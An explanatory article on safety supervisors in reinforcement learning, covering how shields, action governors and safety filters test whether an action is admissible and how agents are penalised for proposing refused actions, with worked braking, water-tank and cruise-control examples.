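# Safety supervisors in reinforcement learning: penalising agents for inadmissible actions

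## What does a safety supervisor do while an agent learns?

A safety supervisor sits between a learning program, here a reinforcement-learning agent, and the machine or process that the agent controls. It checks each action before the machine carries it out. If an action would break a safety limit, or make breaking one unavoidable later, the supervisor sends a different action. Many designs also penalise the agent for the action it proposed, so that over time it proposes fewer such actions. The penalty's effect depends on how the agent learns. Researchers have built supervisors for cruise control, car suspensions, quadrotors, robot arms and video games.

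### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its *environment*, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Control engineers, who wrote much of the literature on supervisors, use different terms. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that they call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and that they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

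The agent's objective is the *return*, which adds up future rewards as well as the present one:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A low γ makes the agent short-sighted. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, it looks roughly two seconds ahead, which is of little use for driving a car that needs four seconds to stop.

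A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from then on. An *action-value function*, usually written Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms use two neural networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates Q. The critic learns from rewards, and the actor shifts towards actions with high estimates. A penalty lowers the critic's estimate for the penalised action in that state and, because the critic generalises, for similar actions in similar states, so the actor becomes less likely to choose them.

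The agent also needs *exploration*. The critic has no good estimate for actions the agent has never tried, so the agent has to try some that look second-rate, often by adding random noise to the policy's choice. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from experience produced by the current policy, while *off-policy* algorithms can also learn from experience produced by other policies, such as a stored record of old attempts. A supervisor complicates learning because it may substitute another action for the one the policy chose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) observe in their survey and benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that off-policy algorithms can learn from the substituted action, whereas on-policy algorithms are based on the assumption that their data came from their own policy.

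### Why trial and error is dangerous on a real machine

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment learns to avoid a disastrous action only by trying it or a similar one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, begin their case for human oversight with this problem. They designated certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes, and agents trained without oversight caused more than ten thousand of them in each game. Catastrophes in a game do no real harm, but Li, Kalabić and Chu (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the engineering equivalents: overheated batteries, broken robots and crashed cars.

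An agent can keep every command within the machine's rated range and still violate other limits. In *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Li, Chu and Kalabić train an agent to adjust an active car suspension, in which a motor pushes between the wheel and the car body. The control force must stay between −10 and 10, the body's vertical acceleration between −2 and 2 for passenger comfort, and the tyre's deflection within a separate limit. The agent explores by adding noise to its chosen action and clipping the result to the permitted range. Clipping enforces only the force limit, not the limits on acceleration and tyre deflection, because a permitted force at the wrong moment can still push the body past its limit.

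Saunders and colleagues discuss some other ways to avoid the danger. An agent can make its mistakes in simulation, but what it learns must then transfer to the real system, and people are especially hard to simulate. It can start by imitating a human, but small departures from the human's behaviour can still end badly, and later reinforcement learning can bring the dangerous behaviour back. Designers can also penalise harm through the reward. This may well produce a safer final policy, but Krasowski and colleagues note that such methods can be unsafe during training, especially early on.

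A supervisor is the option for cases where even the first mistake would do too much damage. But the system then needs a way to recognise a bad action in advance, either a trustworthy model of the machine or a person who watches.

### Once round the loop

The 2019 suspension design is easy to follow because the supervisor is drawn as a separate block with its own signals. One time step goes as follows.

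1. The agent reads the state of the suspension. Its policy, plus exploration noise, produces an action. This is the *desired action*.
2. The supervisor takes the state and the desired action together and tests whether the constraints can still be kept afterwards. If some sequence of later actions would keep them, the desired action is *admissible*. States from which such a sequence exists make up the *safe set*.
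3. An admissible action passes through untouched. If the action fails the test, the supervisor substitutes one that passes, and this counts as an *intervention*. Whatever finally reaches the suspension is the *executed action*.
4. The suspension responds to the executed action and to the bumps in the road, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.
5. If there was an intervention, the supervisor also sends the agent an *intervention penalty*. Some designs subtract a fixed amount. Others scale it by the *discrepancy*, a measure of how far the desired action lay from the executed one.

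The agent therefore receives feedback on two different actions. The new state and the ordinary reward result from the action the machine carried out, while the penalty is for the action the agent requested. Designs differ in how they combine the penalty with the ordinary reward. Saunders and colleagues replace the reward with the penalty on that step; other designs subtract the penalty from the reward.

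Step 3 assumes that an admissible action exists. A supervisor can guarantee this if it starts inside the safe set and has a correct model, but a supervisor that works from estimates can't, so it needs a fallback for when every action fails the test. The shield for simulated driving in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally substitutes the admissible action with the lowest risk, and uses a preset conservative action if none is admissible.

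### Violations and inadmissible actions

A *violation* is a broken constraint. An *inadmissible action* is one that the supervisor refuses, usually before anything has gone wrong. Much of the literature uses the term "unsafe action" for an inadmissible action, which makes it easy to confuse with a violation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and to limit wear the valve has to keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The supervisor forbids opening the valve once the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with nobody drawing water would use up exactly the six litres of room left. Opening the valve is therefore inadmissible at that level, although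 no water has spilled. It might not spill if someone were drawing water, but the supervisor has to allow for the case where nobody is.

Inadmissible actions can thus be harmless, and cautious designs allow for this. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, the safety check may reject safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one. A supervisor can also allow an action that leads to a violation, which happens when its model or judgement is wrong. When Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to block actions in the game Road Runner, the agent's deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not stop entirely.

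Each event can carry its own penalty. A *violation penalty* lowers the reward when harm occurs. It is older and more familiar, but hard to tune. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of reaching for a target among obstacles, where a low collision penalty leads to reckless movements and a high one discourages exploration. An *intervention penalty* lowers the reward when the desired action is inadmissible, whether or not harm follows.

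Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of penalising an agent for catastrophic actions. In their main scheme, the overseer blocks the action and the agent receives a penalty for proposing it. In their baseline, the agent also receives a penalty, but the action goes ahead.

The two penalties also differ in timing. The agent receives an intervention penalty on the same step as the bad choice. A violation penalty may arrive many steps later, when discounting has shrunk it and the critic must estimate which earlier action caused it. If the supervisor prevents every violation during training, the violation penalty is never applied, and the agent learns nothing from it about where the limits lie. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if the refused choice is punished, the agent can learn that it is unsafe without ever violating the specification.

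### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues divide the ways of restricting an agent into three types. *Action replacement* replaces an inadmissible action with an admissible one that need not resemble it, such as a random draw from the admissible actions or the output of a fail-safe controller. *Action projection* replaces it with the closest admissible action, according to a chosen distance measure. *Action masking* removes inadmissible actions before the policy chooses.

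Suppose an agent can command any force from −10 to 10, only forces from −4 to 4 are currently admissible, and the policy outputs 7. A fail-safe replacement might send 0, and a random one could send anything from −4 to 4. Projection sends 4. Masking is less obvious because there is no list of actions from which to remove the inadmissible ones. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version for continuous actions that scales the full range down to the admissible range, so 7 becomes 2.8. This also changes 2 to 0.8, even though 2 was already admissible.

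Under both replacement and projection, the executed action differs from the desired one only when the supervisor has intervened, so the agent can be penalised for the difference. Under projection, the size of the difference measures how far the agent overstepped, which is 3 in the example. Under random replacement, the size depends partly on chance, and a plain record that the supervisor intervened may be the better signal. With discrete actions, such as "brake" and "turn left", there may be no sensible distance at all, which again leaves only the fact of the intervention.

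Masking gives no comparable sign of a refusal, because a policy that can pick only from the admissible actions never proposes an inadmissible one. In the squeezed version, the policy's output differs numerically from the executed force, but this happens for the 2 as well as the 7, so the difference does not mark a refusal. Krasowski and colleagues note that penalties used alongside masking must be based on something else, such as how much the mask has shrunk the set of available actions.

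Authors do not always keep to these labels. The 2019 suspension paper refers to projecting unsafe actions onto the safe set, but its main procedure chooses an admissible action at random. Krasowski and colleagues classify a 2019 active-suspension design by Li and colleagues as replacement.

### A short history, and several names

Work on risk in reinforcement learning goes back at least to the 1990s. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues includes an action-replacement method from 2014, tested on a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. In 2017, two papers described the supervised loop in a general form, taking quite different approaches.

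Alshiekh and colleagues came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". Before learning starts, they compute a *shield* from these rules and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which is masking, or correct the agent's choice after it is made. For the second arrangement, they list two options for the reward a refused action should get, a punishment or the reward that the substitute action earned.

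Saunders and colleagues put a person in the same position. For the first four and a half hours of training, the person watched every frame of the game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and the agent received a penalty each time. A classifier that imitated the person's decisions then took over.

Li, Kalabić and Chu presented their version at the American Control Conference in June 2018. Their supervisor uses a *constraint-admissible set*, built from knowledge of the system, to determine which actions the agent may take in each state. The set regulates exploration, and the agent learns where the constraints lie from a penalty for each regulated action, with the aim that the supervisor should gradually have less to do. They tested it on adaptive cruise control with a fuel-economy objective. In the 2019 follow-up, Li and colleagues explained that they preferred a model to a human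 operator because training takes a great many episodes and people who have to watch all of them make mistakes.

The penalty has never become a standard part of the design. Six of the 17 general-purpose replacement and projection methods tabulated by Krasowski and colleagues use a penalty. The separation between proposed and executed actions has lasted better. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) still uses it, and leaves open whether projection, replacement or a fallback rule connects the two.

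Safety supervisors now go by several names. "Shield" and "safety filter" are both common, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses them for the same component. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call theirs an "action governor" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, and others write "safeguard". The word "supervisor" here has nothing to do with supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023), a supervisor is any mechanism that can disable actions in a state. This is masking, which leaves no refused action to penalise.

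## How does the supervisor decide which actions are admissible?

A supervisor can predict the next state and refuse an action as inadmissible if that state breaks a constraint, but this obvious rule is too weak for any system with momentum.

### A car, an obstacle and half a second

A car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead. It can brake at up to 3 m/s², and it holds each chosen acceleration for 0.5 s. Full braking from 10 m/s takes 10²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 m, so the car can still stop in time. The agent selects an acceleration of 1 m/s².

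Half a second later, the car would be travelling at 10.5 m/s, 14.9 m from the obstacle. It would not have hit anything yet, so the action would pass a test that checks only the next state. But the car needs 18.4 m to stop from that speed, so even with full braking from then on, it would hit the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s.

A supervisor with the one-step test would approve the same acceleration twice more. It would first refuse after 1.5 s, when the car is 3.9 m from the obstacle and moving at 11.5 m/s. Even under full braking, the car would then travel 5.4 m in the next half-second and hit the obstacle.

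The test therefore has to establish that a safe continuation still exists after the action. For this car that is easy, because the safest continuation is always full braking. If the agent picks acceleration *a*, the car has 15 − 0.125a metres left after one step and a speed of 10 + 0.5a. The action is admissible if the distance left is at least the stopping distance:

15 − 0.125a ≥ (10 + 0.5a)² / 6

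Every acceleration from −3 to about −0.95 m/s² is admissible. Even holding a steady speed is inadmissible, since it leaves 15 m when the car needs 16.7 m to stop. If the agent proposes +1 m/s², a supervisor that projects would replace it with about −0.95, a discrepancy of about 1.95 m/s². This is the smallest correction that keeps the car safe, but it takes the car to the edge of the safe set, where it has exactly the room it needs to stop and full braking is the only admissible action.

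### The Robust Action Governor

Few systems have one continuation that is obviously the safest, and the surroundings usually move too. The Robust Action Governor, which Li and colleagues combined with reinforcement learning in 2021, deals with both problems by computing the safe set in advance. It needs a linear model of the machine:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E w(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the executed action and w(k) is a disturbance that nobody can measure. The matrices A, B and E determine how the state, action and disturbance, respectively, affect the next state. The designer must know a bounded set W that contains every possible disturbance, and a set U of actions that the machine can perform. The method assumes nothing about the policy, which can be a half-trained neural network.

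The computation starts from X₀, the set of states that violate a constraint, and works backwards. X₁ adds the states from which, whatever the action, some disturbance could push the system into X₀ on the next step. X₂ adds the states from which some disturbance could always push it into X₁, and so on:

Xₖ = X₀ ∪ {x : for every u in U, some w in W puts Ax + Bu + Ew in Xₖ₋₁}

Li and colleagues call these the *unrecoverable sets*. A state belongs to Xₖ exactly when no policy can guarantee that the system stays out of X₀ for the next k steps. In the braking example, which has no disturbance, the state with 14.9 m left at 10.5 m/s is not in X₃, because full braking keeps the car clear of the obstacle for three steps. The car still hits the obstacle during the fourth step, so the state first appears in X₄.

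The sets grow with k towards a limit, X∞, and the safe set consists of all states outside it. From any state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the next state inside the set for every disturbance in W, so a system that starts there always has an admissible action. No larger safe set exists for the given model and disturbance bounds.

While the machine runs, the governor solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

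minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² over u in U, subject to Ax + Bu + Ew lying in the safe set for every w in W

This is action projection, with a norm that can give some components of the action more weight than others.

The forbidden region may consist of several flat-sided blocks, such as obstacles that a robot has to steer around. For each block the solver must then choose which side the next state should lie on. These either-or choices turn the problem into a mixed-integer quadratic programme, which is harder to solve than an ordinary quadratic programme.

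### The governor in cruise control

Li and colleagues tested the governor on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a set time gap. The agent picks an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² every half-second. The disturbance is the lead car's acceleration, with bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 m/s² taken from a standard city driving cycle.

The constraint requires a headway, the distance to the lead car divided by the follower's speed, of between 1 and 2 s, so falling too far back is also a violation. Below 5 m/s, the constraint uses 5 m/s in place of the true speed, which requires a gap of 5 to 10 m. The agent's reward is highest at a headway of 1.5 s. Before training, the controller targeted a headway of 2.5 s, so it would have broken the constraint without intervention.

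Over 20 experiments, the agent without a governor violated the limits often early in training, and its trained policy still broke the distance limits occasionally. With the governor, there were no violations in training or in the validation runs, where the governor stayed on. The supervised agent also learned faster, even though the learning rule gave it no information about the corrections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the governor keeping the headway within the permitted range, which made the rewards less variable. Each optimisation took around 30 ms on a desktop computer, well within the half-second step.

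The theory predicts zero violations when the simulated lead car respects the assumed limits, so the experiment mainly confirms that the method can be implemented at a usable speed. It provides little evidence about real roads. The guarantee doesn't cover emergency stops, in which a lead driver brakes much harder than 1.5 m/s².

The exact safe set is a limit, but a practical computation has to stop after a finite number of rounds. Li and colleagues stopped after ten, or five seconds of driving. Stopping too early is dangerous because it leaves doomed states in the set that the supervisor treats as safe. In the braking example, a supervisor that used X₃ would approve the acceleration of +1. The designer has to continue until further rounds change the set little or not at all.

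The follow-up *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to machines that switch between several linear models and have uncertain parameters, such as an imprecisely known mass. The test case is the soft landing of a mass on a spring whose stiffness changes when it stretches far enough, with an actuator that can pull but not push. In this wider setting, an admissible action is guaranteed to exist only under an extra mathematical condition, which the paper shows holds in many cases.

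The follow-up also trains a neural network to imitate the supervised controller, so the machine no longer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The network can break constraints, and the authors suggest it for applications that tolerate slight violations.

### Searching for one safe plan at a time

Computing a whole safe set in advance becomes expensive as the number of state variables grows. For Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that handles nonlinear systems by solving partial differential equations, the cost rises exponentially. A *predictive safety filter* avoids this by looking for a single safe continuation from the present state. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write out the standard version for a linear system. At each step the filter searches for a sequence of N actions that meets three conditions:

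- the first action is as close as possible to the desired one;
- all N predicted states and actions satisfy the constraints;
- the final state lies in a *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The machine carries out the first action of the plan, and the filter then plans afresh.

Without the terminal set, a plan could satisfy every constraint for N steps and still end at high speed a metre from a wall. In the braking example, the terminal set could be the states in which the car has stopped short of the obstacle. The plan must then be long enough for the car to stop. Six half-second steps are too few, so no plan exists. With seven, the car can stop only if the first action is −2 m/s² or harder. With eight, the first action can be as gentle as the true limit of −0.95 m/s².

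The filter needs a good model, a terminal set and enough computing power to solve the problem at every step. Yin and colleagues point out that the computing time is both long and hard to predict. If the solver finds no plan at some step, the machine can keep following the last plan it found, which still leads to the terminal set. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because a place that is safe now may not be safe later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee in that case.

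Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, also rely on a known controller, but they use it to build the safe set. They start with states in which this backup controller holds the system steady and safe. Then they repeatedly add states from which the backup controller satisfies the constraints and leads, under every disturbance, to a state already in the set. The system may leave the resulting set temporarily, as long as the backup controller keeps it within the constraints and brings it back. Such sets can be easier to find and simpler to store than sets the system must never leave.

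### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the search with a formula. The designer finds a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The supervisor then accepts an action only if h does not fall too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(s)

The constant α is positive. The condition lets h drop quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge. For the car, h can be the distance left minus the stopping distance, so h is 3.3 m at the start. The condition then allows accelerations up to −2 m/s² with α = 1 per second, and up to −1 m/s² with α = 2 per second. A smaller α therefore makes the supervisor step in earlier.

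For many machines this condition is linear in the action, so finding the closest admissible action is an ordinary quadratic programme. The difficulty is finding h, which Krasowski and colleagues call non-trivial, especially when obstacles move.

The formula also applies to a single instant, whereas a digital controller holds each action for some time. With α = 3, the condition lets the car hold its speed at 10 m/s, which would be fine if the supervisor could tighten the limit continuously. But holding that speed for half a second leaves the car with 1.7 m less than it needs to stop. Li and colleagues therefore built their governor on a step-by-step model from the start.

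Barrier functions exist for step-by-step models, and Fang and colleagues compared one with their own governor. Both kept a two-variable system within its limits. But when the actions also have limits, a barrier-function supervisor of this kind may reach a state where no available action satisfies its condition. There is a proof that this cannot happen with the governor.

### Rules about sequences

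Some safety rules concern the order of events. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, each valve setting must last at least three seconds, so the water level alone does not determine whether the valve may move. Their shield translates such rules into an *automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions that records how far each rule has progressed. A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes roughly how the tank can behave.

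Together the two automata define a game, which has 602 states in the tank example. The environment picks the next observation, the shield picks an action, and the environment wins if a rule is ever broken. Standard algorithms find the *winning region*, the states from which the shield can always prevent a rule from being broken. This region corresponds to the governor's safe set, with the environment's moves in place of the disturbance. An action is admissible if it leads to a state in the winning region whatever the next observation is.

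Under the calculated rules, the agent must not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the agent must open the valve and keep it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Closing it earlier could let the tank run dry, because the valve would have to stay shut for three seconds while up to a litre a second flowed out.

The guarantee holds only while the real tank behaves as the abstraction allows. If the tank does something the abstraction excludes, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the game counts as won and the guarantee no longer applies. The method is also restricted to small problems, according to Krasowski and colleagues, because the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

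### Supervisors that can only say no

In the theory of *discrete-event systems*, which models a process as a string of labelled events, a supervisor can disable actions but cannot choose one. Some events, such as breakdowns, are uncontrollable, meaning that the supervisor cannot disable them. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) applies this theory to reinforcement learning. It uses a *controllability condition* that designers can check before training. The condition holds if, after any permitted sequence of events, every uncontrollable event that could happen next produces another permitted sequence. A supervisor that enforces the whole specification exists only if this condition holds.

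In their example, two robots pass items through a buffer that holds one item. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up, and only to an empty buffer. It might pick up an item while the buffer is full, expecting the second robot to empty it. If the second robot then breaks down, the first must either miss its deadline or deliver to a full buffer, so the specification fails the condition.

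The theory also identifies the closest specification that a supervisor can enforce. Here, that specification forbids the first robot from picking anything up until the buffer is empty.

Admissibility can depend on how the agent reached a state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* describes a robot that may malfunction if it makes two right turns in a row. The supervisor bars a right turn at a given square if the robot has just made one, and allows it otherwise. The supervisor needs no model of the environment for this, because the rule depends only on the robot's own actions. To enforce a rule against hitting walls, it would have to know where the walls are.

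### Learning the test from data

Where no trustworthy model exists, designers can estimate admissibility from experience. A *safety critic* is a network that predicts the amount or risk of harm that will follow an action in a given state. The supervisor refuses actions whose prediction exceeds a threshold. Other methods start from a small set the designer believes is safe and enlarge it as data accumulate. Krasowski and colleagues class both learned and probabilistic tests as offering weaker guarantees, because they can occasionally allow unsafe actions.

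Yin and colleagues try to recover a firmer guarantee by keeping the mathematical form of a predictive filter but learning its constraint coefficients through reinforcement learning. The filter is itself the agent. It loses reward for breaking a constraint or changing the desired action, and earns a bonus for leaving that action almost unchanged. In their benchmarks it was safer than conventional predictive filters, intervened less and took less computing time. Because it learns partly from its own violations, it has to train somewhere that violations can be tolerated.

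After training, a separate calculation searches for a safe state and a desired action for which the filter's output would take the system out of the safe set. If no such pair exists, the filter is safe from every state in the set. This proof requires the matrices A and B of a linear model, although training can be done without a model. It also assumes that the filter's solver runs until it converges, whereas a fixed number of iterations, such as ten, is enough during training.

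### Refusing actions that were safe

A supervisor is *permissive* if it refuses few actions that would have been safe. Most supervisors with hard guarantees give up some permissiveness because, as Krasowski and colleagues explain, verification usually uses a simplified model that allows more outcomes than can occur.

Suppose the designer of the car's supervisor is unsure of the brakes and assumes they can deliver only 2.8 m/s² instead of 3. The largest admissible acceleration then falls from −0.95 to about −1.55 m/s², so a 7 per cent reduction in the assumed braking increases the minimum required deceleration by more than half. If the brakes can deliver 3 m/s², the supervisor unnecessarily rejects every action between −1.55 and −0.95 m/s².

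Other margins exist because they simplify the calculations. In the example of Fang and colleagues, the disturbance is a fixed function of the position, sin(10x₁), but the designer treats it as an unknown that could take any value from −1 to 1. This allows simple linear methods, but the supervisor then also guards against disturbances that can't occur at a given position. The 2022 governor of Li and colleagues has a safe set made of several pieces, and its online test requires all possible next states to fall within the same piece. Next states spread over several pieces would be equally safe, but harder to check.

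Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible for a given abstraction of the environment. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that nothing afterwards could reliably prevent. The actual environment may not be one of those, so a coarse abstraction gives a restrictive shield.

An overly cautious supervisor can reduce the agent's performance. In the grid world of *Constrained Exploration*, one rule lets the agent move right only after two consecutive moves up. The agent can therefore never move right in the lowest two rows, and it will miss the best route if that route requires such a move. The paper gives a test for whether a set of rules still allows the original optimum, but the test requires a known environment with no randomness.

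The problem is extreme for driving and robot supervisors, because other people could always do something that makes a collision inevitable. Krasowski and colleagues describe a common compromise called *legal* or *passive safety*, which does not hold the agent responsible for unavoidable violations that others cause. Another way to reduce caution is to learn the disturbance bounds from data instead of assuming the worst. This allows the agent more actions, but the guarantee then holds only if the data included disturbances as large as those the machine will meet.

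## How is the discrepancy turned into a penalty?

Designs with an intervention penalty usually subtract it from the ordinary reward. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give the general form:

penalised reward = R(s, a_executed) − α P(a_desired, a_executed)

R is the ordinary reward for what the machine actually did, P measures the discrepancy between the two actions, and α is the penalty weight. The designer must choose P, α, and which of the two actions the learning algorithm should link to the result.

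### Constants, distances and squares

The simplest P is 1 at every intervention and 0 otherwise, so each refused action reduces the reward by α. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses constant penalties of very different sizes. The pendulum-balancing agent can earn at most 5 per step and loses 1 per intervention. The spacecraft-docking agent loses only 0.001 per intervention, but it earns 0.0125 for each metre it moves closer to its target, so one intervention cancels the reward for 8 cm of progress.

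A constant ignores how far the agent overstepped. The usual alternatives are the distance between the two actions and its square:

P = ‖a_desired − a_executed‖ or P = ‖a_desired − a_executed‖²

For a single number, such as an acceleration, the distance is the absolute difference. For an action with several components, such as the thrusts of four rotors, it is the square root of the summed squared differences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose the squared distance for their quadrotor after trying other forms.

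In the braking example, a supervisor that projects replaces any acceleration above about −0.95 m/s² with that value. With a penalty weight of 1, the three forms give:

| Desired acceleration (m/s²) | Executed | Constant | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0 | −0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| +1 | −0.95 | 1 | 1.95 | 3.81 |
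| +3 | −0.95 | 1 | 3.95 | 15.61 |

Under the constant penalty, an agent that lowers its request from +3 to 0 gains nothing, although it has moved most of the way to an admissible action, because the penalty stays the same until the action is admissible. If the penalty is the distance to the limit, it falls by the same amount for each unit the request moves towards the limit. Squaring the distance penalises large oversteps heavily but small ones very little. At −0.9, near the limit, the penalty is almost zero, so the agent has little reason to correct the remaining error.

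The weight also depends on the units. If the designer rescales the accelerations from [−3, 3] to [−1, 1], the distance for a request of +1 falls from 1.95 to 0.65, and its square falls from 3.81 to 0.42. To keep the same penalty, the designer has to multiply the weight by three if the penalty uses the distance, or by nine if it uses the square.

Distance penalties work best with projection. If the supervisor instead responds to every inadmissible request with full braking at −3, a request of −0.9 lies 2.1 from the executed action, while a request of −0.96 is admissible and incurs no penalty. Even a tiny overstep then receives a large penalty, much as it would with a constant penalty.

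### Charging for future effort

All these penalties are zero for admissible actions. The 2019 suspension design of Li and colleagues also charges for an admissible action if it leaves a lot of corrective work for later. Its reward is:

r = −c − αE if the action is admissible, and r = −G if it is not

The ordinary cost c reflects passenger discomfort. E is the smallest total control effort that keeps the system within its limits over the following steps. Here α weights that effort rather than a discrepancy. G is a large fixed cost.

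In the braking example, the car holds each deceleration for half a second, so stopping from a speed v takes later decelerations that add up to 2v. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² now, its speed after the step is 8.5 m/s and E is 17. If it brakes at 2 m/s², its speed is 9 m/s and E is 18. Both actions are admissible, but with α = 0.2 the gentler one adds 0.2 more to the penalty. This gives the agent a small incentive to stay away from the edge of the safe set even before any of its actions is refused.

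An inadmissible action has no E, so the agent receives −G in place of the ordinary reward. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the 2018 predecessor, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also replaced the reward with a fixed penalty. When G is 100 and the ordinary cost is a few hundredths, replacing the reward has almost the same effect as subtracting G from it.

### Which action goes on record

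A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). Off-policy algorithms usually keep these records in a *replay buffer*, a large store from which they draw random samples for training. After an intervention, either of two actions could go into the record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in the record, which they call learning tuples.

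Suppose the car's agent selects +1, the supervisor executes −0.95 instead, and the step earns an ordinary reward of 2. With a distance penalty of weight 1, the four options are as follows.

| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Naive* | +1 | 2 |
| *Adaption penalty* | +1 | 2 − 1.95 = 0.05 |
| *Safe action* | −0.95 | 2 |
| *Both* | +1, and separately −0.95 | 0.05 for the first, 2 for the second |

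In every record, the next state has the car 15.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 9.5 m/s. This is the actual result of the executed action, even in records that list the other action.

With the naive tuple, the agent learns what happens when it requests an action from a supervised machine. Requests of +1 and +3 both lead to gentle braking and a reward of 2, as does a request of −0.95 itself. The agent can't distinguish these requests by their recorded outcomes, a problem called action aliasing. The adaption penalty keeps the same record but lowers the reward for requests that the supervisor has to change.

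The safe-action tuple accurately records the effect of −0.95. But it doesn't record that the agent proposed +1, so the critic has to estimate the value of +1 from nearby actions. The last option stores both tuples, adding one for +1 that includes the penalty.

The first two options suit on-policy algorithms best because both record the action the policy chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the result as learning in a protected environment, meaning that the algorithm treats the supervisor as part of the environment. Off-policy algorithms can use any of the four options.

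The difficulty with the safe-action tuple shows up in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm. PPO adjusts the policy according to how probable the old and new policies make each recorded action. A policy that nearly always selects acceleration gives braking a tiny probability, yet with a supervisor in place the car may brake at every step near the obstacle. The recorded actions then misrepresent the policy's behaviour. Projection adds another distortion, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, because it moves every inadmissible action to the edge of the admissible range. The machine therefore tries actions on that edge far more often than those inside the range.

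Of the survey's 11 replacement and projection methods without a penalty, five use the naive tuple and two use the safe-action tuple. The other four use a special learning algorithm, apply the supervisor only after training, or have no tuple listed.

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the options on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They averaged the results over five algorithms, with ten training runs each. The adaption penalty gave the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which even exceeded the average for agents without a supervisor. The safe-action tuple and the combination helped only under projection and lowered performance under replacement.

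These averages support using a penalty, at least on this task. They combine three off-policy algorithms with two versions of PPO, so they don't show whether the safe-action tuple suits off-policy learning better.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes an agent with two critics. One estimates task performance from the executed action, and the other estimates future penalties from the desired action. The agent therefore never has to store a penalty for the desired action in the same record as a reward earned by the executed action.

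### Punishment or credit for a blocked action

Alshiekh and colleagues face the same choice with their shield. The executed action always gets the environment's reward, and the blocked action gets either a punishment or the same reward as the action that replaced it.

Suppose the water tank holds 94 litres, the agent asks to open the valve and the shield keeps it closed. Under the first option, the agent lowers its estimate for "open" at this level and updates its estimate for "keep closed" with the reward it received. This matches the combination that Krasowski and colleagues call *both*. Under the second option, "open" gets the same reward as "keep closed", so the agent may well learn a policy that asks to open the valve at 94 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem in that, because the shield always replaces the request with a safe action.

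The shield has to stay on after training, whether the agent is credited or punished for blocked actions. Credit gives it no reason to avoid them, and punishment does but can't guarantee that the final policy will exclude every inadmissible action.

Their agents can also submit a ranked list instead of a single action. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, or selects another action if every action on the list is unsafe. An agent that submits three unsafe actions can therefore make four updates from a single step, one for each blocked action and one for the action executed.

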